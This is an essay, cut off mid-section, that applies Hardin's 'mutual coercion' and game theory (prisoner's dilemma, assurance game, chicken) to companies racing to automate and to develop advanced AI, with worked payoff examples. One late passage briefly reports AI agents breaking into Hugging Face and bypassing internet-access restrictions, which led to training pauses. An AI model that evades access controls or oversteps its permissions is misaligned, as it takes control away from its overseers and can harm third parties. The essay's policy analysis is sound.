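# Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon, as a remedy for races to automate

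## Hardin's phrase and the argument it stands for

Mutual coercion is a rule, backed by a penalty, that people agree to impose on one another and on themselves. The phrase comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). He had in mind taxes, parking fines and other burdens that people accept because everyone else has to bear them too. Such rules might also remedy a race to automate, a competition in which each company or state hands work or decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) sooner than it would if its rivals held back. Such a race can weaken human oversight, which is people's actual ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does.

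Suppose two health insurers, Alder and Birch, each use an AI system to decide which treatments to pay for, and each employs physicians to review the system's refusals before they are sent. The physicians catch mistakes but are expensive. Alder's directors want to keep theirs, and would if Birch did the same. Birch lets its reviewers go, cuts its premiums and starts to win Alder's customers, and within a year Alder has let its reviewers go as well. Premiums have fallen by about the same amount at both companies, so neither has gained on the other. Both now send out refusals that nobody on the staff can explain, and both face lawsuits over them. Both boards would gladly return to the old arrangement, but neither will rehire its reviewers unless the other does too.

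Legislatures have begun to pass rules of the kind that would help these imaginary companies. The Social Science Research Council describes a wave of American bills with "human-in-the-loop" provisions, which require a person to take part in an automated decision, and reports that Washington State passed a law in 2026 requiring physicians to review algorithmic decisions. Such a law binds all competitors, so none of them loses customers to another by obeying it.

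### Two games that look alike

Alder and Birch are in a social dilemma. Each makes a choice that is sensible for itself, but together their choices leave both worse off than a joint alternative would. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* gives the prisoner's dilemma as the simplest example and the tragedy of the commons as the most famous.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and so both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Put the insurers in the suspects' place, with Alder's payoff first in each cell and a higher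 number better:

| | Birch keeps its checks | Birch drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps its checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder drops its checks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch keeps its checks, Alder gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If Birch drops its checks, Alder gets 1 by dropping and 0 by keeping. Dropping is therefore Alder's dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both drop their checks and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by keeping them. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by that order alone. A player does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. The result does not depend on suspicion or error either,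 since Alder needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should drop the checks, and a promise from Birch does not change those payoffs.

The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, separated this situation from a near neighbour. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the difference. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, breaking ranks pays even when everyone else cooperates. In an assurance game, cooperating becomes each player's best choice once all the others cooperate. The insurers would be in an assurance game if, say, employers and hospitals shunned any insurer that went without reviewers while its rival kept them:

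| | Birch keeps its checks | Birch drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps its checks** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder drops its checks** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here neither company gains by being the first to drop its checks or the first to restore them, so the bad outcome is as stable as the good one, and Alder's choice depends on its confidence in Birch. If *p* is the probability that Birch keeps its checks, keeping is worth 4*p* to Alder and dropping is worth 3, so Alder should keep its reviewers only if it puts *p* above three quarters. This is harder with more companies. If the payoff of 4 required ten rivals to keep their checks, and each was independently 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all ten would is about 60 per cent. Because that is below three quarters, a careful board would drop the checks, even though every company in the industry preferred to keep them and each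 was likely to do so.

When Alder's directors say they would keep the checks if Birch did, they may be describing either table. They may mean only that they prefer joint restraint to a general breakdown, which is true in both. Or they may mean that they would keep paying their reviewers even if they knew Birch was keeping its checks and they could take its customers, which is false in the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. A regulator has good reason to find out which game the companies are in, because the two require different amounts of force. In the assurance game, reliable news of what Birch is doing may be enough, and a fine of 1 for dropping the checks would lower the confidence Alder needs in Birch from 75 to 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, such news doesn't help and only the penalty works. A fine of 2 cuts the payoff for dropping the checks from 4 to 2 when the other company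 keeps them, and from 1 to −1 when it does not. Keeping them pays 3 and 0 in those cases, so both companies now do better to keep their reviewers, and each gets 3 without paying the fine.

Neither table includes patients. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts externalities among the main reasons why governments intervene in the economy. A patient whose treatment Alder wrongly refuses bears an external cost. That is a good reason for a rule, but it does not show that the insurers are trapped. They might be content to save the reviewers' wages even though patients are harmed, and then a rule would protect patients without benefiting the insurers. Anyone arguing that the companies themselves should welcome the rule has to identify losses that fall on the companies.

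A free rider is someone who benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden, as Birch would if it traded on the public's trust in insurers while Alder alone paid for the checks that earned the trust. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions under which people have a reason to free ride: the benefit each receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each person loses more by contributing than he gets back from his contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. The last condition fits a large fishing fleet better than an industry of five or six companies that watch one another closely, where one company's retreat may lead all the others to retreat too. Cullity also distinguishes cases in which people must contribute something from cases in which they must refrain from something, such as polluting. Oversight involves both,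 because a company pays reviewers and also forgoes the speed it could have had without them.

### The herdsman, the conscience and the parking meter

Hardin begins his essay with the nuclear arms race. Two writers on nuclear strategy, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, had concluded that the great powers were growing steadily stronger but less secure, and that no advance in science would solve this problem. Hardin took from them the idea of a problem with no technical solution, one that people can solve only by changing their values or their ideas of morality. His own subject was population, and he wanted society to give up what he called the freedom to breed. Policies of this kind later had a grim record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the essay with more than 58,000 citations and attributes its influence largely to one short passage about a pasture. Hardin had found the scenario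 in an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

The pasture is open to all. Each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal to his herd. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so he adds the animal. The other herdsmen reason the same way, and they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

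Hardin's figures are imprecise. If the gain is 1 and the total loss is also 1, the extra animal only moves wealth from the other herdsmen to its owner, and the group is no poorer. The tragedy needs a total loss larger than the gain and a private share of that loss smaller than the gain. If the gain is 1, the total loss is *d* and there are *n* herdsmen, a herdsman adds the animal whenever *d*/*n* is below 1, and the group loses whenever *d* is above 1. The tragedy therefore occurs for every *d* between 1 and *n*. With ten herdsmen and a loss of 3, an extra animal brings its owner a net gain of 0.7 and leaves the group worse off by 2. If all ten add an animal, each is worse off by 2.

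While the pasture still has room, *d* is close to zero and nobody has a reason to stop anyone else. Hardin concluded from this that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman who shot a bison only for its tongue when the herds were vast was not wasteful in any important sense, but the same act in 1968, with a few thousand bison left, would have appalled everyone. Automation may work in a similar way. When the first insurer dismisses its reviewers, plenty of people elsewhere still know how to judge a claim, but that is no longer true when the last insurer does it.

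The pasture also differs from a textbook prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, herdsmen who keep every animal off the grass do not get the best total result, because an untouched pasture feeds nobody. The temptation to graze also grows as others hold back, so penalties strong enough to overcome it could restrict grazing more than is useful. A rule on oversight could likewise go too far by making physicians reread thousands of decisions that no one has reason to doubt.

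Hardin gives two arguments against the gentler remedy of asking people to behave. One is Darwinian. People differ in how readily they respond to an appeal to have fewer children, and those who ignore it leave more descendants, so over the generations the appeal breeds out the conscience it relies on. Hardin thought the argument applied to any commons, and that it held whether parents passed on the trait by heredity or by upbringing. It is speculative as a claim about human populations, since Charles Galton Darwin, from whom Hardin took it, allowed that the process might need hundreds of generations. In a market, similar selection can happen within a few years. If Alder listens to an appeal and Birch does not, Alder loses customers, and the share of the industry run by scrupulous directors shrinks without anyone having changed his mind. This happens only where a firm loses customers by being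 scrupulous, as it does in the first table but not in the second.

Hardin also argued that a person asked to hold back for the common good hears that others will condemn him as a bad citizen if he refuses, but will secretly think him a simpleton if he agrees and stands aside while they help themselves. He linked such double messages to mental illness, citing psychiatric authority that his argument does not need. The useful part of the argument is that an appeal to responsibility without sanctions asks for a sacrifice and offers nothing in exchange, not even the same sacrifice from others. Hardin called such an appeal "a verbal counterfeit for a substantial quid pro quo". His examples were American presidents who urged steel companies to follow voluntary price guidelines and labour unions to moderate their wage demands.

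Hardin overstated the case for coercion. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The players did not always defect, although the theory of the time predicted that they would. John Nash replied, correctly, that the result was not evidence about a game played once, but companies rarely meet only once. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later objected that Hardin had misunderstood real commons, whose users often make and keep their own rules. Neither point shows that appeals to conscience are enough on their own, but both show that there are more options between exhortation and enforcement by the state than Hardin's essay allows.

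Hardin proposed instead to change the arrangements under which people choose. A bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and society stops him by ensuring that it is not one, without exceptions or regret for his lost freedom. Most of the coercion Hardin described is milder. Taxes are compulsory because voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience. Parking meters and fines let a driver stay as long as he likes but make it steadily more expensive, leaving him with what Hardin called "carefully biased options". Hardin remarked that an advertising man would call this persuasion, but he preferred the candour of the word "coercion". He also described a case where the coercion lapsed. One Christmas, the city of Leominster, Massachusetts, covered its downtown meters and offered free parking, which made the spaces a commons again when they were scarcest.

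His coercion thus includes prices as well as bans. For the insurers, it could mean a charge on every unreviewed refusal or a law against such refusals. The parking meter is also a better model for them than the law against bank robbery, because the meter helps the same drivers who grumble about it find a space. The law against robbery restrains a few people for the sake of the many, since most people never want to rob a bank.

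Hardin's full formula is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". People who quote it usually stop at "agreed" or "agreed upon", but the rest changes its meaning. Because the formula requires only a majority, it permits force against people who voted no. The people affected by a rule are also not the same as the people subject to it. Alder and Birch can settle the matter between them if only insurers count as affected, but if patients count, they far outnumber the insurers and could impose a rule that neither company wants, or refuse one because they would rather have the lower premiums. Hardin did not say how to decide who counts as affected.

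### The argument in six premises

Applied to a race to automate, Hardin's reasoning comes to this:

1. The race leaves its participants worse off, by their own lights, than a joint alternative would.
2. No participant can escape the race alone, and bare promises to hold back fail.
3. A rule binding all of them would free each to do what it prefers.
4. Those affected agree to the rule, or others may hold them to it without their having agreed.
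5. Someone can enforce the rule, which means detecting breaches and making them cost more than they bring in.
6. The rule and its enforcer together are better than the race.

If all six hold, it is right to force everyone in the race to keep the rule, including those who would break it if they could.

The form of the argument is much older than Hardin. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds its first full expression in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where it is used to justify the state. In Hobbes's version, everyone would prefer the peace that mutual restraint brings, but without a government no one has an incentive to restrain himself. Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, asks whether enforcing cooperation in such predicaments would be justified, and whether the people concerned ought to welcome it. Payoff tables cannot settle either question, because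 they bear only on the first three premises. Someone could grant all three and still deny that anyone has the right to impose the rule or the means to enforce it.

The political scientist Beryl Crowe challenged Hardin on this point in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* (1969). Crowe argued that Hardin's essay assumes people can agree on a common measure for weighing unlike goods, that they can then agree on coercion that will work, and that administrators will go on protecting the commons afterwards. Crowe doubted all three assumptions, and challenged the last by describing a life cycle common to regulatory agencies. A public outcry creates the agency, the public is reassured and stops paying attention, and the organized interests the agency was supposed to restrain keep up their pressure until it serves them and draws its staff from their ranks. An agency for AI oversight would face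 companies with a great deal of money and most of the expertise.

Hardin had seen the danger. He quoted the old question of who will watch the watchers, called it a perpetual reminder of dangers we cannot avoid, and asked for "corrective feedbacks" to keep the custodians honest, without describing any. His main defence was to compare reform with doing nothing, which is also a policy and has evils that critics who reject a reform for its flaws usually forget to count. "Injustice is preferable to total ruin", he wrote of private property and inheritance. The comparison is fair, but much of its force depends on the alternative being ruin. A clumsy and partly captured regulator may still be better than a race that ends in catastrophe, but it may not be better than one that ends in cheaper insurance and more wrongful refusals.

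## Whether the race to automate is a trap

Companies are in a trap if each saves more than it loses by dropping a worker or a check, but together they lose more than they save when all of them do it. The argument's first premise is that a race to automate is such a trap, and part of its second is that no company can get out alone. Whether these claims are true depends on how large the losses are and who bears them.

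The fullest attempt to show such a trap is *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which concerns jobs rather than oversight. It starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but the dismissed workers then buy less, and other firms lose most of those sales. Every firm might therefore foresee the fall in sales and still automate.

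### Ten firms and their customers

The model describes one sector with *N* identical firms. A person costs *w* per task and an AI system costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's goods. A dismissed worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, through a new job or through benefits, so each automated task lowers the sector's sales by

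ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firms all produce the same amount and sell at the same price, so they share the sector's revenue equally, and a firm that automates bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. It comes out ahead when *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, that is, when *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*. The firms as a group come out ahead only when *s* is greater than ℓ. If the saving falls between ℓ/*N* and ℓ, each firm does best to automate and all end up poorer.

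Suppose there are ten firms, a worker costs 1 per task and an AI system 0.6. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 20 per cent of their wages. Then *s* is 0.4 and ℓ is 0.64, of which each firm bears 0.064. Compared with a sector where nobody automates, profits per task change as follows:

| What the ten firms do | Change in profit per task |
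|---|---|
| One automates and nine hold back | +0.336 for the one that automates |
| All ten automate | −0.24 for each |
| Nine automate and one holds back | −0.576 for the one that holds back |

A firm whose nine rivals all automate loses 0.24 if it joins them and 0.576 if it does not. Automating is better by 0.336 whatever its rivals do, so it is a dominant strategy. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they all lose when they all automate. Two firms would be enough to create this dilemma, since ℓ/*s* is only 1.6. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss of 0.64, so competition makes the firms worse off here.

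Because some tasks are harder to automate than others, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add an integration cost that rises as a firm automates more of its work, at a rate set by *k*. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit would be highest at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, provided both shares lie between zero and one. One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ of 0.5, η of 0.3 and *k* of 1. For these values, the formulas give 65 per cent of tasks automated, although 35 per cent would be best for all seven firms.

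They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). For the ten firms this is 0.576. A firm that automated alone would then end up with 0.336 − 0.576, a loss of 0.24, and it would lose the same amount by automating whatever the others did. So no firm automates, and no firm pays the tax. Any tax above 0.336 would also stop them, but a tax of 0.576 still allows worthwhile automation. If the cost of AI fell to 0.3, the saving of 0.7 would exceed the full loss of 0.64. A firm taxed at 0.576 would then automate and keep 0.06, which is what the ten firms together gain from each such task. Like Hardin's parking meter, the tax charges for an action without forbidding it.

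Most other remedies fail in the model because they do not remove the 0.336 advantage of automating. A basic income goes to everyone, so it adds the same amount to sales whatever a firm does. If it raised revenue by 0.3 per task, every figure in the table would rise by 0.3 and automating would still be better by 0.336. A 25 per cent tax on profits would reduce the advantage to 0.252 but not reverse it. Workers could bargain with their employer for severance pay, which would make dismissals more expensive and keep some spending in the sector, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which are not part of that bargain. Retraining and employee shareholding narrow the gap but, under ordinary conditions, do not close it.

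Bargaining among the firms comes closer to working. If seven of the ten held back, each would lose 0.192 because the other three automated, which is better than the 0.24 it loses when everyone automates. But each outsider would gain 0.208, so every member of the group would do better to leave it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily see how much work their rivals have automated, and cannot easily undo mass layoffs.

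### What the layoff model leaves open

The result depends on how quickly people find new work. If dismissed workers in the ten-firm example recovered half their wages instead of a fifth, ℓ would fall to 0.4, equal to the saving, and the firms would no longer lose by automating together. If they recovered more than half, the firms would jointly choose to automate everything. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, so that η was above 1, firms would automate too little, because each would capture only part of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that economies have often eventually reabsorbed workers at higher wages, but point to evidence that the people displaced suffered large and lasting losses. Their verdict on basic income is also limited, because wage insurance paid only to those who lose their jobs raises η. Such insurance does not discourage firms from automating,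 but it reduces the sales lost with each automated task, which narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for all of them.

A more serious difficulty is the value of λ, the fraction of their income that workers spend on their own sector's goods. It is unrealistic to assume that Alder's reviewers spend 80 per cent of their pay on health insurance. If they and their colleagues across the industry spent 5 per cent, ℓ would be 0.04, and ten insurers that all automated would each gain 0.36 per task. Other businesses, such as supermarkets and landlords, would lose the rest of the spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single sector understates the harm, since layoffs in one sector reduce sales in all the others. They may be right about the size of the harm, but the insurers would not be in a trap, because they would all gain from automating. A rule that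 benefited the firms it bound would have to cover much of the economy.

The firms in the model are identical. If one of the ten could run its AI for 0.1 per task instead of 0.6, it would save 0.9 per task and gain 0.26 even when all ten automated, so it would have no reason to want the rule. The firms also choose only once, whereas real companies can watch one another and respond, although irreversible layoffs would weaken any response.

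In the paper, the "cooperative optimum" is the level of automation that earns the owners most. It gives no weight to workers' wages or to customers' possible gains from lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose this standard because it is the hardest for a tax to meet. It also suits Hardin's argument, whose first premise concerns whether the racers lose by their own standards. But it does not establish that society as a whole would gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure of welfare understates what each dollar buys when AI raises output and prices fall.

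Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026, as evidence that firms are heading toward such a trap. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But firms would also lay off workers if automation were simply profitable. Falling profits as layoffs spread would be the sign of a trap, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough to cause this. They describe their finding as a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

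### Whether dropping oversight is the same kind of choice

When Alder dismisses its physicians, the main harm is bad decisions that nobody catches, though the shops the physicians used to visit also lose a little business. The test for a trap is the same as before, but the company's own share of the loss need not be 1/*N*. If a patient sues over a wrongful refusal, the loss falls on the insurer that sent it. A scandal may turn the public against every insurer, and a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system could harm its makers and everyone else alike. A company has good reason to prevent losses that fall on itself, but much less reason to prevent losses that spread to others.

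A rule that binds all competitors equally removes only the pressure that comes from competing, and some pressure to drop oversight would exist without rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a finding by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that, as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to oversee it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive. A monopolist would also face that cost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates three things that drive developers of advanced AI to race: impatience for profits, the risk each imposes on others, and the contest for a prize. An impatient developer would hurry even if it had no competitors.

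An early model of the problem gives several answers, depending on its parameter values. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethical guidelines. The model divides a community into groups, and each member either gives something up to comply or doesn't comply. If too few comply, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Over time, people tend to copy whoever is doing better.

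Suppose each member of a group starts with 1, complying costs 0.1, the expected loss from failure is 0.5, and at least half the group must comply to avoid failure. A member whose choice tips the balance ends up with 0.9 by complying and 0.5 otherwise. In every other case, complying just costs 0.1. Complying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tipping the balance is above one in five. In groups of five drawn at random from a large community, this is true when between 24 and 76 per cent of the community complies. Compliance dies out if it starts below 24 per cent, and settles at around 76 per cent if it starts above 24 per cent. In groups of twenty, the chance never exceeds about 18 per cent, so compliance dies out wherever it starts.

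Groups of twenty are thus in a prisoner's dilemma, and groups of five have two stable outcomes, one good and one bad. LaCroix and Mohseni also found rare cases in which everyone ends up complying. Cooperation is more likely when groups are small, compliance requires little sacrifice, and people think failure would be harmful and is likely. It is mildly encouraging that only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI. But compliance in the model depends on the danger people perceive, so a company that underrates the danger will not comply, however great the danger really is.

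Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, reaches a much firmer conclusion. It lists five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy:

- several actors decide independently;
- each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others;
- pressing ahead is every actor's dominant strategy;
- all would be better off if all held back;
- something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a common authority or of any way to check who is complying.

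Dasdan finds all five conditions in the development of transformative AI. The list is a useful checklist, but the third and fourth conditions together define a prisoner's dilemma, so the finding depends on whether AI development meets those two.

Dasdan argues that pressing ahead is the dominant strategy because a company that does so while its rivals wait wins a decisive lead, and a company that waits while they press ahead faces elimination. To the objection that a likely winner might prefer the race, Dasdan replies that hasty development would make even winning a loss on average, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too. But if winning is worth less than nothing, a company whose rivals have stopped should stop too, and pressing ahead is no longer dominant. Dasdan could answer that a company developing alone would have time to be careful, but then the danger comes from both sides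 hurrying, which is a different game again. Dasdan's historical cases are similarly loose. They include bank runs, but a depositor who is confident that the others will leave their money in the bank gains nothing by rushing to withdraw, so a bank run is an assurance game.

Dasdan acknowledges that the argument depends on leaders taking catastrophic risk into account. If they discount it, the race is just a wasteful contest of duplicated research and bidding wars for talent. That could still leave all the companies worse off, but it would be a much weaker reason for coercion.

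Whether a race is a trap can depend heavily on a single number, as a game devised for experiments shows. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), both earn 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. Unsafe development is dominant, but a single round is not a dilemma, because two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The dilemma comes from a risk that builds up over the whole race. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same game, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and at the end a company that has been unsafe may lose everything it has earned, including the prize.

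Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 each. Two that are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding the loss. The safe pair does better only if the chance of losing everything is above about 13 per cent, and in that case both companies would prefer a rule requiring safety. Companies may therefore race into losses they would jointly prefer to avoid, even though the risk in this game falls only on the company that takes it.

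Choosing how much oversight to apply and choosing how fast to move may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, or assurance game. Although this is a classification and not a measurement, there is a reason for it. Careful review may be worthwhile for a company once customers and regulators expect it of everyone, while a head start in capabilities is most valuable when nobody else has one.

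### The case that the race is an assurance game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a teacher of philosophy, argues that the usual description of the race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leaves out what happens if the winner loses control of what it has built. In that description, each side wants both to stop but must build in case the other does.

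Winning is worth *W*, a disaster is worth −*D*, and *q* is the chance that the winner loses control. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is more than 0 only if *q* is below a threshold of *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *q* is above the threshold, a side that is sure its rival will pause should pause too. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

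The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that, if both sides build, each is equally likely to win. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, this gives the first two columns of figures below. The last column drops a further assumption, that the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do.

| | Disaster risk 5% | Disaster risk 20% | Risk 5% with one builder, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
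| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the other pauses | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Pause while the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is 5 per cent and an assurance game if it is 20 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and that other leaders of AI companies have refused to call it zero. It concludes that, by their own estimates, an agreement to pause is possible and would need verification and assurance more than punishment.

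The turning point does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a rival's victory does not by itself make a pause impossible. It does change how much each side has to trust the other. If losing is as bad as winning is good and the risk is 20 per cent, pausing is the better choice when the other side is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, that figure rises to 71 per cent. The required trust also rises near the turning point. At a risk of 11 per cent, with losing again only as bad as winning is good, a side would need to be about 90 per cent sure that its rival would pause. Two governments in an assurance game could therefore still build if they distrust each other.

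The last column is closer to what people usually mean by a race, since the danger of a race is supposed to come from haste. Each side would most like to build alone, and the worst result comes when both build. This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who head towards each other to see who will swerve. In a research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving transformative AI, the Effective Altruism Foundation lists chicken among the social dilemmas, along with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but notes that arms races are usually modelled as prisoner's dilemmas. In chicken, either side can avoid the worst outcome on its own by giving way, which leaves it with −1.4 instead of −1.8. But each would rather the other gave way, and may try to be the first to commit to building.

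The prisoner's dilemma can return if each side believes it is more competent than its rival. Suppose each side thinks its own system would carry a 5 per cent risk and its rival's 20 per cent. To each side, building alone then looks worth 0.5, letting the rival build alone looks worth −2.6, and a race looks worth −1.05. Each will build regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two powers racing for advanced AI, calls a related problem the Saviour's Trap. It arises from the racers' differing beliefs about safety or differing investments in it. Better evidence about risk might do more to end such a race than a fine would.

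In other cases the racers see no dilemma. A side that expects to win nine times out of ten, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, values the race at 0.31 and would refuse a joint pause worth 0. If both sides have these expectations, both will refuse, even though they cannot both be right and the race is worth −0.45 to each on average. Someone who knew this might want to stop them for their own good, but Hardin's argument would not support that, because it relies on people wanting the rule themselves.

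How highly someone values victory can have the same effect. One reader of the essay pointed out that a person who thinks superintelligence might save him from ageing and death may see winning as nearly as good as disaster is bad. If he gives them equal weight, the turning point moves from 10 per cent to 50.

### Racing in view of a rival

These games all treat building as a single decision, but companies adjust their speed as they go and can partly observe their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each vary their speed of development between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a constant rate somewhere in between. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capabilities are no further along than safety research. Once they pull ahead, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.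 The risk increases as capabilities get further ahead of safety research.

The outcome depends on the rate of disaster a racing firm faces, expressed as a single equivalent rate. Suppose that a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capabilities and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. The formulas then give two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, the possibilities are these:

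- Below 0.5, the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them moving at the pace of safety research for good.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and both firms earn more by pacing.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a firm in front would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

When the risk is below 0.5, the two firms also earn more from racing than from pacing. Racing is never the only stable outcome when both would do better to pace, so the firms are never in a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is low, the public may have good reason to slow the firms down, but they would earn less as a result. When the risk is moderate, each firm may need only confidence that the other will pace in order to pace as well.

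A firm still cannot easily leave the race on its own. In one of the paper's examples, with a rate of 0.9, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the firm does. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the firm, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. That difference of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep it racing, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

Secrecy can turn the race into a trap. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival finds out. In part of the moderate range of risk, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. If it is longer, the firms race even though both would prefer not to. Pacing is stable at any delay if the risk is high enough, and unstable at any delay if the risk is low.

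The model is limited evidence about oversight because it has only two firms, their actions don't affect the progress of safety research, and they can be careful only by going slowly. A real company could develop slowly with nobody checking its systems, or quickly with a large staff of reviewers. But if the model is roughly right about speed, a rule requiring companies to disclose their internal capabilities could achieve much of what Hardin expected from penalties.

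### A dropped pledge and several pauses

The conduct of the leading companies in 2026 fits more than one of these accounts. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it gave up the promise in February. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would one in an assurance game that doubted its rivals. The condition does show that Anthropic thought the downside of pausing depended on how close its competitors were.

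Later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (September 2026) said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (August 2026) said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models in late September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access.

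These pauses refute the strongest claim about the trap, that no company can ever afford to stop alone. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses do not happen, but now some have. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies can leave the race. OpenAI paused after its own systems failed, which exposed it to investigation and loss of trust regardless of what its rivals did. A company in that position may save money by stopping. Anthropic's abandoned promise covered a wider range of dangers, including some that other companies would share.

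The summer pauses were also short, partial and close together, so neither company spent long falling behind the other. OpenAI's September pause may be a better test, because the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If it kept to that for many months while its rivals went on training, it would be hard to argue that racing is its dominant strategy.

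## Hobbes on why promises need a common power

If the leading companies would all rather go slowly, they could promise one another to do so. The argument's second premise is that bare promises of this kind fail. The classic defence of that claim is in *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes set out to explain why people need a government. Many scholars once thought he assumed that everyone is selfish, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, most now reject the view that he built his moral theory on selfishness. His argument requires only a few greedy people and a great deal of distrust.

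### How modest people come to strike first

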